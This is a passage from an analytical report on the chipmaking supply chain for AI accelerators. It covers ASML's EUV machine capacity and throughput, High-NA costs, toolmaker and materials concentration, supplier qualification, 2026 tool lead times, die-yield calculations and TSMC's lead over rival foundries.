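| 2026 | about 65 | Company forecast |
| 2027 | about 85 | Company plan |
| 2028 | about 110 | Under study |

By October, ASML had announced that its planned supply would no longer fully meet demand in either 2027 or 2028, as Jacob (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*. The company is now looking for more capacity in 2028, perhaps another dozen machines, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

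Much of the growth has to come from faster assembly. ASML is cutting the time it takes to build a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. If floor space is the limit, it could then build 38 to 47 percent more machines a year in the same halls. Two rises of 30 percent amount to 69 percent, so faster assembly would be enough for the first rise but not for both. Fouquet nevertheless told analysts in July that both would fit into the existing clean rooms, according to the transcript in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The first phase of a second Dutch campus will not open until 2029.

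Plans like this have slipped before. In late 2022, ASML planned capacity for 90 EUV systems a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. It shipped about half that number in 2025. Weak demand may explain part of the gap, since ASML designed the expansion so that it could activate the added capacity when customers needed it.

### From machines to wafers

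The number of wafers one machine can support in a year is

W = r × 8,760 × u / L

where r is the number of wafers it exposes per hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, u is the share of those hours in which it works at that speed, and L is the number of EUV layers on each wafer. With 230 wafers an hour, 70 percent use and 20 layers, the answer is about 70,000.

The layer count matches Patel's figure for 3-nanometre wafers. ASML's annual report gives the speed as 230 wafers an hour in one place and 220 in another, which changes the result by only 4 percent. The 70 percent is an assumption. Patel instead uses 75 wafers an hour, with the machine running 90 percent of the time.

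| Case | Wafers per hour | Use | Finished wafers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model, rated speed | 160 | 70% | 49,000 |
| Current model, rated speed | 230 | 70% | 70,500 |
| Model due in early 2027, rated speed | 260 | 70% | 79,700 |
| Patel's working figures | 75 | 90% | 29,600 |

The rated speeds assume a particular dose of light, and a layer that needs more light takes longer. Patel left out the improvements in newer machines to simplify his calculation, so his figure probably fits the older fleet better than a new machine, while 70,000 is nearer the upper end of what a new machine achieves.

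The gap affects estimates of how many machines are needed to supply data centres. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators needs 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. Together, these wafers need about 2 million EUV exposures. At his working speed, that would occupy 3.4 machines for a year, which he rounds to 3.5. At the rated speed and 70 percent use, it would occupy 1.4 machines.

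EUV machines cost little compared with the data centres that depend on them. Patel puts three and a half machines at $1.2 billion and a gigawatt of data centre at about $50 billion, a ratio of 2.4 percent, and the machines keep working for years afterwards. His price of about $340 million per machine may be somewhat high, since ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV systems in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each.

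### More wafers from the same machines

Chipmakers can also raise output by buying upgrades from ASML that make their installed machines faster. Strong demand for these upgrades pushed ASML's service and upgrade revenue about €400 million above forecast in the third quarter of 2026. Patel estimates that 250 to 300 machines are installed. A 10 percent gain in output across all of them would add as much capacity as 25 to 30 new machines, roughly a third of the number planned for 2027.

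New machines are also getting faster. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that the 30 percent rise in units for 2027 would add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines do, because the slower model is going out of production. For later machines, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source in 2025, compared with a present level of about 500 watts, according to Patel.

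The other option is to use fewer EUV layers. Cutting from 25 layers to 20 would let the same machines process 25 percent more wafers. TSMC's N3E process uses far fewer EUV layers than its first 3-nanometre version, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. But N3E also packs transistors less densely, which makes each wafer worth less to an accelerator designer. Memory makers, meanwhile, are replacing DUV multiple patterning with single EUV exposures, which saves them money but takes up more EUV machine time.

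### High-NA machines

ASML's newest EUV machines raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. By the Rayleigh criterion, this shrinks the smallest printable feature by 40 percent. Shilov (2024), in *ASML to Ship Multiple High-NA Tools in 2025, Expands Production Capacities*, gives the reduction as 13 nanometres to 8. A standard machine can also reach 8 nanometres, but it needs two exposures.

Chipmakers have argued for years about whether one High-NA exposure is cheaper than two standard ones. Shilov put the price at €350 million for a High-NA machine and €170 million for a standard one. The current High-NA model handles 175 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for a standard machine, so at those prices the machine cost of one High-NA exposure was about 2.7 times that of a standard exposure. SemiAnalysis' *ASML Dilemma*, an older analysis, also found double exposure much cheaper. Standard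 machines have since become more expensive. If a High-NA machine costs $400 million, as Jacob reports, and a standard one costs about $270 million, the average from the third quarter of 2026, the ratio falls to about two. The choice then depends on the savings from using fewer masks and etching steps, and on whether High-NA machines run as reliably as the older ones. Fouquet says the cost advantage will come when the High-NA platform matures.

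Intel is furthest ahead with High-NA. In July 2026 it was using High-NA machines in volume production for some layers of its 18A laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel has also qualified standard machines for those layers, so it does not yet depend on High-NA. It plans to use High-NA machines for its 14A process in 2028. Samsung and TSMC committed to High-NA in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Samsung plans to start with DRAM in 2028 and add processors later. TSMC will start in 2030 or 2031, according to Tom's Hardware.

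One High-NA machine can do the work of about one and a half standard machines on a layer that would otherwise need two exposures. High-NA machines will do little for accelerator production before 2030, since TSMC makes most accelerator dies. They also put more strain on Zeiss, because their mirrors weigh about ten times as much as standard ones.

### Will EUV become the binding constraint?

Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. He argues that shortages of power or packaging ease sooner than a shortage of lithography machines, because a data centre takes less than a year to build and a chip factory takes two or three. He expects ASML to make a little over 100 EUV machines a year by the end of the decade, and he blames the limited output on suppliers who don't believe the demand forecasts and so expand too slowly.

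ASML's October announcement supports him, and Han Dieperink, an investor in the company, concluded that "ASML itself is now the bottleneck". ASML was also a bottleneck at the peak of the pandemic boom, when it could meet only about half of demand, according to van Gerven (2026) in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*.

Van Gerven also argues that chipmakers' caution may limit chip production before the supply of ASML's machines does. Chipmakers remember earlier busts and may build factories more slowly than AI companies would like, and so not need all the machines ASML could sell. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it did not expect an equipment shortage to constrain its expansion. Demand could also weaken. Janardan Menon, an analyst at Jefferies, points to doubts about financing for AI projects and power for data centres.

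Unmet orders are imperfect evidence. Buyers who fear a shortage tend to order early and to order more than they need, although ASML now asks for down payments that Dassen called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. The orders also reflect demand for products other than accelerators. Memory makers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter, and much of their DRAM goes into those other products.

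Patel's forecast depends most on his figure for machine speed. He expects about 700 EUV machines in use by 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could supply 200 gigawatts of accelerators a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants 52 gigawatts a year by then, and a few rivals with similar ambitions would use up the rest, leaving nothing for phones and computers. At 1.4 machines per gigawatt, the same fleet could supply about 500 gigawatts a year, and EUV capacity would probably not limit accelerator production before 2030. ASML has also raised its plans since Patel spoke and could now reach 110 machines a year in 2028. A shortage late in the decade is plausible, but only if AI demand reaches the scale Altman describes and the machines run far below their rated speed.

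## Other chipmaking tools and materials

Lithography is one step in a cycle that a 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 times. Other companies make the tools for the other steps.

### The processing cycle

First, a deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of insulator, metal or silicon. A coating track then spins on liquid photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that records the pattern, and bakes it. After exposure in the lithography machine, the wafer returns to the track, where a developer washes away the unwanted resist. An etching tool removes the film wherever the resist is gone. A cleaning tool strips off the remaining resist and stray particles, and inspection tools look for defects and check the width and position of the lines. On some layers a polisher also flattens the surface, because an uneven wafer would put parts of the next exposure out of focus.

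| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 91% |
| Metal plating | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 100% |
| Furnace deposition | Kokusai, Tokyo Electron | 84% |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron, Screen | 96% |
| Exposure with EUV light | ASML | 100% |
| Etching of conductors | Lam Research, Applied Materials | 84% |
| Etching of insulators | Tokyo Electron | 60% |
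| | Lam Research | 36% |
| Wet cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron | 72% |
| Polishing | Applied Materials, Ebara | most |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | over half |

The exact market shares for tools other than EUV machines come from Lin and are several years old. Chinese toolmakers gained market share in polishing, dry etching and deposition between 2019 and 2024, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, so the American and Japanese shares are probably somewhat lower now.

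ASM International, a Dutch company, leads in atomic layer deposition. Its tools alternate between two gases. Each gas stops reacting once it has covered the surface, so the film grows one layer of atoms at a time. The newest transistors need this control because their gates wrap all the way around the channel that carries the current.

These companies compete less than their overlapping product lists suggest. In insulator etching, the market shares of Tokyo Electron and Lam alone give a concentration index of 4,896, about the same as in a market split equally between two firms.

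### Tools with one or two suppliers

The market for coating tracks is among the most concentrated tool markets after EUV machines. Tokyo Electron had 91 percent of it in 2025, according to the investment research site Envalith. That share alone puts the concentration index at 8,281 or more, above the figure for advanced packaging. The track connects directly to the lithography machine, and the time between exposure and baking affects the width of the printed lines, so chipmakers tune the track, the resist and the lithography machine together. Tokyo Electron also sells tools for the steps before and after this one. TrendForce's *Japanese Equipment Giant TEL Emerges as Major Winner as EUV Orders Surge* (2024) describes it as the only company with equipment for deposition, coating, etching and cleaning.

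Lam is trying to eliminate the need for the track with a dry resist, which forms on the wafer from a vapour instead of being spun on as a liquid. In October 2026 Lam raised its forecast for cumulative revenue from this technology by $1 billion, to $2.5 billion by the end of the decade, as Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits* reported. SemiAnalysis' *Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, JSR Battle It Out* put the market for EUV resists, coaters and developers at more than $5 billion, so Lam expects to win a foothold rather than replace the track.

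Mask writers draw the patterns on photomasks with electron beams. This method is too slow for wafers but acceptable for a mask that will print thousands of them. According to Lin, two Japanese firms, JEOL and NuFlare, account for 91 percent of electron-beam writing tools. NuFlare's main rival for EUV masks is IMS Nanofabrication of Austria, whose machines write with many beams at once.

The mask then has to be inspected, because a defect on it would repeat in every field of every wafer. Lasertec of Japan is the only supplier of EUV mask inspection systems, according to Japan Corporate History & Strategy's *Semiconductor Equipment*, though this is true only of machines that inspect with EUV light. KLA sells inspection tools that use longer wavelengths, and a chipmaker can also print a test wafer and examine that, but both substitutes can miss defects or take longer.

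As with EUV machines, losing Lasertec or Tokyo Electron would hurt new factories before existing ones. Chipmakers would have much less time to respond if they lost a material they use every day.

### Materials

Chipmakers spend little on materials compared with what they earn. SEMI (2026) put sales of wafer-fabrication materials at $45.8 billion in 2025, or about 6 percent of that year's chip sales of roughly $790 billion. Any single material accounts for a small fraction of that spending, so the danger is again a shortage, not a higher price.

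The figures in the table are approximate. Akimitsu reports the wafer and gallium shares. The others are rough industry estimates, precise enough for ranking the inputs but not for planning a stockpile.

| Input | Leading suppliers | Share | How long it keeps | Time to qualify a new supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | 90% | about a year, sealed | 6–12 months |
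| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm, Sumitomo Chemical | about 90% | 6–12 months, chilled | 1–2 years |
| EUV mask blanks | Hoya, AGC | nearly all | months once coated with resist | 1–2 years |
| Ultra-pure quartz | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | 70–90% | indefinitely | about a year |
| Helium | United States, Qatar | most | about six weeks as a liquid | months |
| Gallium | China | 99% | years | months |

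Chipmakers rarely disclose how many weeks' supply of each material they hold, but shelf life limits how much they can stockpile. A company could store several years' worth of gallium in a small warehouse, but not of photoresist, which degrades, or liquid helium, which slowly boils away even in an insulated tank. Factories use helium to cool wafers during processing and can recycle some of it.

Mask writers draw chip patterns on plates called mask blanks. One flaw buried in the mirror layers of an EUV blank can ruin it. Chipmakers need far fewer blanks than wafers, so the market is small and few glassmakers have reason to enter it.

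Quartz enters the supply chain at the wafer stage, several steps before the accelerator. Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles and pull a single crystal from the melt. The quartz must be very pure because its impurities would pass into the crystal. Most quartz of the required purity comes from around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. If the mines there closed, stocks of quartz, crucibles, crystals and wafers would all have to run down before a foundry had to stop, so the industry would have some warning.

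Gallium has the highest concentration index of the materials, but its absence would not stop a foundry making processor dies, because those are silicon. Gallium is used in power converters and some of the lasers that link servers. Older silicon power chips can replace some of it, though they are less efficient. Akimitsu also points out that gallium has no deposits of its own and is a trace by-product of aluminium ore. Many countries refine that ore, so China's position rests on processing plants that others could build. Photoresist is a more dangerous dependence for accelerators, despite its lower index.

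### Why a new supplier takes so long

When a supplier fails, another company may already make a material with the same chemical formula, but a chipmaker still has to prove that the replacement works in its own process. The steps below are typical for a material such as photoresist, and the durations are illustrative.

1. The new supplier sends samples from several batches, and the chipmaker measures their impurities, sometimes in parts per trillion (4 weeks).
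2. Engineers run test wafers through only the steps that use the material. They adjust the light dose and baking temperature until the lines come out as before (6 weeks).
3. They split a production batch, use the old material on one half and the new one on the other, and send both through the whole factory (14 weeks).
4. They run the finished chips hot and at raised voltage, commonly for 1,000 hours, to find early failures (6 weeks).
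5. The foundry notifies its customers, who may repeat some of the tests before they accept the change (13 weeks).

The total is 43 weeks, or about ten months, if every test succeeds the first time. Extra spending cannot shorten the third step much. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* that fabrication involves hundreds of steps over several months.

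Small losses of yield are also hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a change of size d in a yield of p, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, engineers need about this many dies in each half of the test:

n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

If the yield is 70 percent and engineers want to detect a fall of one percentage point, each half needs about 33,000 dies. A wafer holds only about 60 of the largest processor dies, so that is about 550 wafers per half. In practice, engineers rely on quicker measurements, such as line widths and defect counts, and accept some risk of missing a small loss.

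A chipmaker has little reason to take that risk while its current supplier is delivering. Suppose a new resist saves $20 per wafer, and each wafer has 60 dies that are worth $1,000 each if they work. A drop in yield of one percentage point would cost $600 per wafer. Chipmakers therefore tend to stay with the materials and tools they have already approved, which the industry calls the process of record. Envalith lists Tokyo Electron's process-of-record positions among the company's main strengths, and says the company holds the entire market for one kind of etching that the newest transistors require.

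A chipmaker with an approved second supplier may still have to wait for that supplier to build a plant. Specialty chemicals often come from small companies with limited capacity, and Moody's warns in *Semiconductors in 2026* (2026) that alternative sources are often already fully booked.

### Why Japan holds so many of these positions

Kodak developed photoresist in the United States in the 1950s, according to Mizuho Bank, and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo began work on the first Japanese version in 1962. JSR, Sumitomo Chemical, Fujifilm and Shin-Etsu followed. Many Japanese suppliers started in a related business. Fujifilm made camera film, Hoya and AGC made glass, and JSR made synthetic rubber.

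In the late 1980s Japanese companies sold about half of the world's chips, and Japanese suppliers could develop materials alongside these nearby customers. Japan's chipmakers later lost most of that lead to South Korea and Taiwan, but the suppliers had decades of experience and kept selling to the new leaders. Qualification probably did much to preserve their position, since Samsung and TSMC had little to gain by replacing a material that worked. Most of these markets are also too small for a large chemical company to justify years of unpaid testing.

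This history explains materials and coating tracks better than chipmaking tools in general, since American firms kept their lead in deposition and conductor etching through the same decades. Japanese ownership may not be permanent. A state-backed fund bought JSR in 2024, and Lapedus discusses a possible sale in *The Latest News In Lithography*. JSR owns Inpria, an American developer of metal-based EUV resists, so a new owner would also acquire one of the few alternatives to conventional EUV resist.

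### One small supplier or five large ones

To see when extra suppliers help, suppose a single company makes a material and has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that stops production for 12 months. Its customers hold three months of stock and cannot qualify another supplier in time. They would lose nine months of output in an accident, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 months of output a year.

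With five equal suppliers, each facing the same risk, an accident somewhere is nearly five times as likely, but each accident removes only a fifth of supply. If every chipmaker can use every supplier's product, a year without that fifth uses up 2.4 months of stock, and no factory has to stop. But if each chipmaker has qualified only one supplier, a fifth of the industry still loses nine months. The expected loss is then 5 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 9 = 0.18 months, the same as with one supplier. Adding suppliers therefore lowers the average loss only when chipmakers qualify more than one of them.

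Akimitsu cites supporting evidence from Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that natural disasters at suppliers hurt customers most when the input was specific and hard to replace.

A small sole supplier poses a greater risk of a sudden stop than a large toolmaker such as Applied Materials, especially if it sells a consumable that chipmakers cannot store for long. That risk is also cheaper to remove, because a few large customers could pay for a second resist plant and share the cost of qualifying it. Duplicating Applied Materials would take many billions of dollars and probably decades.

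As with design software, having several suppliers gives little protection against an export ban that stops them all. Salkić and colleagues used a language model to rank the risks in documents from five companies, including the wafer maker Siltronic and the gas supplier Air Liquide, and trade restrictions ranked highest. Their scoring gave geopolitical risks extra weight, so the ranking is weak evidence that trade restrictions are the largest danger, though it confirms that the companies worry about them.

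A large market can also limit growth when all its suppliers are full at once, and chipmaking tools came close to that in 2026.

### Tool lead times in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the five largest toolmakers were taking 1.5 to 2 times as long as before to deliver their main tools, according to TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026). CNews' *Заказанного три года ждут* (2026) reports even longer waits for some of their parts. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported a smaller increase in delivery times in the autumn.

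| Equipment or part | Earlier wait | Wait in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tools from the five largest makers | about 6 months | up to 12 months | CNews |
| Etching and deposition tools | about 6 months | 12 months | TrendForce |
| Chipmaking tools in general | 3–6 months | up to 8 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Packaging tools | 4 months | at least 6 months | CNews |
| High-end packaging and test tools | not given | over 18 months | TrendForce |
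| Parts for deposition tools | 4 months | up to 10 months | CNews |
| Radio-frequency power supplies | not given | up to 24 months | TrendForce |
| Some Japanese laser parts | not given | 40 months | CNews |

Reported lead times differ, partly because each figure covers a different mix of tools. The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026) gives 18 months to two years as typical. The reports agree that lead times are getting longer, and most attribute this to delays in getting parts. A laser component ordered in September 2026 with a 40-month wait would arrive in January 2030.

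Parts makers have been slow to expand because they fear that demand will fall before a new line pays for itself. Expanding would take them 12 to 18 months according to *Мир уперся в трехлетнюю очередь за компонентами для фабрик чипов* (2026), or two to three years according to 俊熹 (2026), in *半导体设备交期翻倍，一石激起千层浪*. The chip shortage also delays toolmakers, whose machines contain chips. 莊, in *AI供應鏈再拉警報*, reports that Korean makers of inspection tools were waiting up to 52 weeks for programmable chips that used to take 8 to 10. One of them had to postpone a delivery to Samsung by about three months.

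Toolmakers can ship more even as waits lengthen, because the average wait equals the backlog of orders divided by the rate of delivery. SEMI's July forecast, which 俊熹 cites, has equipment sales growing 23 percent in 2026. If the wait doubled while deliveries grew by that much, the backlog must have grown to about 2.5 times its earlier size. Some of that backlog is probably precautionary. *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that both memory makers were considering ordering earlier, which would lengthen the queue for everyone. Some of the sales growth also comes from higher tool prices, which were one reason TSMC raised its investment budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

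Lam provides the clearest evidence of delay. In October it disclosed that parts shortages would push some December shipments into the following quarter. An analyst put the amount at $300 million to $400 million, or roughly 4 percent of Lam's expected quarterly revenue, though Lam would not confirm the figure. Its chief executive, Tim Archer, expected to catch up "very shortly" and said the problem was nothing like the pandemic shortages. Applied Materials' chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told analysts in November that growth in 2027 would depend on how quickly the supply chain could expand, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMAT CEO Says Chip Demand Robust, Adds ‘Multiyear’ Fab Investments Are Needed*. Both companies gain when customers order early, but Lam's disclosure is more credible because the late shipments reduced its revenue that quarter.

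A longer wait for tools delays a new factory only if they arrive after the building is ready. Construction takes two or three years, so a chipmaker that orders early enough can wait 12 months for tools without delaying the factory. This is harder when a chipmaker decides late that it needs more tools. By July TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as many tools as it had first estimated, and it placed this year's orders at existing prices instead of bargaining for discounts, according to Tom's Hardware. Existing factories can do little to make up for delays, because the industry was already running at about 100 percent of capacity, according to Lam's finance chief in MarketBeat's *Lam Research Sees Advanced Packaging Growth Above 70%*.

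During the previous shortage, in 2022, waits for equipment reached 18 to 30 months. TrendForce's *Material Shortages Impede Semiconductor Equipment Lead Time* (2022) cut its forecast of foundry capacity growth for 2023 from 10 percent to 8, which would leave the industry with about 2 percent less capacity at the end of 2023 than planned. The 2026 delays are mostly shorter, but they affect the advanced factories that make accelerators and memory, so the loss there could be larger than the industry-wide average. Korean industry officials told The Korea Times in October that it was still difficult to call the situation a bottleneck. Lam expects ten major new factories to open in 2027, all of which will need tools from the same few companies.

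## Manufacturing the processor dies

A chip factory, or fab, runs all these tools together around the clock. One company, TSMC, makes the processor dies for nearly all the leading accelerators.

### From tape-out to finished wafer

After tape-out, making the photomasks for an advanced chip takes several weeks. The foundry then builds the transistors on bare wafers by etching their channels, implanting atoms that change how well the silicon conducts, and forming the gates that switch the current. Next, it adds a dozen or more layers of metal wiring to connect the transistors. Finally, it tests every die on the wafer electrically with fine probes, so that the packager knows which ones to use.

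A common rule of thumb allows 1 to 1.5 days per lithography layer, or 10 to 15 weeks for 70 layers. Packaging begins about 8 weeks before the accelerator ships, so the wafers have to start 18 to 23 weeks before shipment. Epoch AI's figure of 16 weeks falls partway through wafer processing, so an order starting from bare silicon takes a few weeks longer. A foundry can move urgent wafers to the front of every queue, but that delays other customers' wafers.

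### Which process each accelerator uses

Epoch AI lists the manufacturing processes used to make the main accelerators of 2025. The entries for Rubin, Trainium3 and the MI400 series come from the designers' announcements.

| Designer | Accelerator | TSMC process |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper, Blackwell | 4N and 4NP, versions of N5 |
| Nvidia | Rubin | N3 |
| Google | TPU v6 | N5 |
| Google | TPU v7 | N3 |
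| Amazon | Trainium2 | N5 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | N3 |
| AMD | MI350 | N3 |
| AMD | MI400 series | N2 and N3 |

Most new designs have moved to N3, where they compete for wafers with phone and laptop chips.

### How many dies work

The processor die in Nvidia's H100, a Hopper accelerator, measures 814 square millimetres. That is close to the largest die a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure, which is 858. The number of whole dies that fit on a wafer is roughly

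N ≈ πr² / A − 2πr / √(2A)

where r is the wafer's radius and A is the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. With a radius of 150 millimetres, the result is 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies.

Some of them will contain a defect, such as a stray particle that breaks a wire. If defects fall at random, the Poisson formula gives the share of dies with none:

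Y = e^(−A × D)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Foundries keep their figures secret, but 0.1 is a reasonable round number for a mature process. At that density, an 814 mm² die has an average of 0.814 defects, so the yield is 44 percent, or about 28 perfect dies per wafer.

Nvidia can also sell many of the dies that have defects. The full H100 die has 144 identical compute units, and the main version of the product uses 132 of them. If a defect ruins one unit, Nvidia switches that unit off. It also switches off units on perfect dies, so that every H100 of that version has the same number of working units.

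If such spare units cover 60 percent of the die, only a defect in the other 40 percent is fatal, so the usable yield is e^(−0.4 × 0.814), or 72 percent. A die could have more than 12 faulty units, but this almost never happens because the 60 percent covered by spare units has only half a defect on average.

| Defects per cm² | Perfect dies per wafer | Usable dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42 | 54 |
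| 0.1 | 28 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 33 |

The 60 percent is an assumption, and real defects tend to cluster, so more dies escape them than the formula predicts. Still, the table shows why a foundry's defect rate matters so much to an accelerator designer, since doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 eliminates more than half of the perfect dies and about a quarter of the usable ones.

Smaller dies are less likely to contain defects. A wafer holds about 140 dies half the size of the H100's, and at 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 93 of them are defect-free, enough for 46 pairs. AMD builds its accelerators from many small dies partly for this reason, though joining them requires more work in packaging.

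At 45 usable dies per wafer, a million accelerators with one H100-sized die each would need about 22,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's foundries made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for the 2025 production window, so these accelerators would have used less than 1 percent of the supply. Blackwell has two large dies per package and needs about twice as many wafers.

### TSMC's share and spending

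Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced-node wafers. Across all processes, TSMC had 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC 5.4 percent.

TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter, 41 percent more than a year earlier. The table shows how the company's reported sources of wafer revenue shifted.

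| Process | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | 3% | 8% |
| N3 | 30% | 33% |
| N5, including N4 | 33% | 28% |
| N7 | 11% | 10% |
| Older processes | 23% | 21% |

N5 sales hardly changed in dollars between the two quarters, even though N5's share of revenue fell, because total revenue rose 16 percent. N3 sales grew by more than 25 percent. TSMC shipped 4.48 million wafers in total in the third quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), and N2 and N3 were still a relatively small part of them.

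TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, a range it kept in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Advanced processes get 70 to 80 percent of the budget, and packaging, testing and mask making share another 10 to 20 percent. TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, according to Market Business News, so it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter to reach its range, compared with $13.8 billion in the third.

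### Why TSMC leads

TSMC's high volume helps it find defects sooner. Detecting a one-percentage-point change in the yield of a large die takes about 1,100 wafers, by the calculation used earlier for new materials. A foundry that starts 100,000 wafers a month on a process reaches that number in eight hours, while one that starts 5,000 a month needs almost a week for each improvement it tests.

Unlike Samsung and Intel, TSMC also sells no processors or other chips of its own, so a designer can hand over its plans without helping a competitor. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei named technology, manufacturing and customer trust as the fundamentals of the business. As an example of trust, he said that TSMC does not suddenly multiply its prices by four or five. This restraint has limits, as TSMC's gross margin rose from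 59.5 percent to 66.4 percent in a year, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*.

Design software adds to TSMC's lead. EDA vendors and sellers of licensed circuit blocks prepare their products for TSMC's processes first because most customers use TSMC, and customers stay partly because those products are ready.

TSMC's proposed fab in Brazos County, Texas, would cost $22.6 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's capital spending was almost five times the revenue of Samsung's foundry business.

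The gap also reflects Samsung's lack of the yields and large customers it would need to fill such fabs. It could pay for several of them, since the company as a whole held about $157 billion in cash in the third quarter, thanks largely to memory.

### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

| Foundry | Newest process | Outside customers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2 nm | Tesla; Groq on an older process | In production in South Korea, with a Texas fab close to trial runs |
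| Intel | 18A | One, unnamed | In volume production, almost entirely for Intel's own processors |
| Rapidus | 2 nm | No volume customer as of July | Prototypes only |

Samsung has the most experience making chips for others, but its share of foundry revenue fell from 12.4 percent in early 2023 to 5.9 percent in mid-2026, according to TrendForce. Its quarterly sales have stayed between roughly $2.9 billion and $3.8 billion since 2024, while TSMC's have risen sharply.

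Samsung's largest publicly known foundry order is a $16.5 billion agreement with Tesla. Samsung plans to make Tesla's AI6 chip in Taylor, Texas, from the second half of 2027. The Taylor fab is about two years behind schedule. Construction began in 2022, and a trial run could start in the second half of December 2026, according to World Journal's *三星德州晶片廠據傳最快12月試產 二號廠也將動工*. A second fab there, 1.5 times as large, is due in 2030.

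Tesla's chips are mainly for cars and robots, so they are weak evidence of Samsung's ability to make the largest data-centre dies. An order from Broadcom, which designs accelerators with Google and others, would be better evidence. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, describes such an order as possible and dependent on yields at Taylor. Samsung also has little spare capacity on its older lines. AI Central's newsletter *Sold Out* (2026) reports that orders have filled Samsung's 4-nanometre capacity through 2027.

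Intel mass-produces laptop and server processors on its 18A process. In November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for the process, as Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* reported. The customer will use a newer version, 18A-P, which entered early production in June. Tan also acknowledged that Intel cannot meet demand for its own server processors, so outside customers will have to compete with Intel's products for manufacturing capacity. Intel's next process, 14A, is due to reach volume production in 2028.

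Tan put the 18A yield at 70 percent, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* notes that he did not say which kind of yield he meant. Die size matters just as much. If 70 percent of 100 mm² dies are perfect, the Poisson formula implies 0.36 defects per square centimetre. At that density, only 5 percent of H100-sized dies would be perfect, and about 31 percent would be usable with the same spare units as before. Intel could still make accelerators from small dies, but the 70 percent figure does not show that 18A is ready for the largest ones.

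Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with $15 billion in state support, is the furthest from being an alternative. It missed a target to show working memory cells in the summer of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). These cells are among the first circuits a new process must produce correctly, because processors contain hundreds of millions of them. Rapidus still plans to start making standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), citing Nikkei, reports that the company has postponed its chips for AI data centres until at least the financial year beginning in April 2028 because their design kit is not ready.

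These three could take some orders from TSMC before 2028, most likely for server processors and smaller AI chips. None has shown that it can make a leading accelerator in volume.

### Moving a design to another foundry

A designer cannot send the same files to two foundries. The RTL code carries over, but almost everything after it depends on the process. Foundries differ in how fast their transistors switch, the sizes of their standard cells, and the spacing their rules allow between wires. To switch foundries, the team has to repeat synthesis, placement, routing and all the final checks with a new design kit. It also needs another set of masks and versions of its licensed interface blocks that work on the new process.

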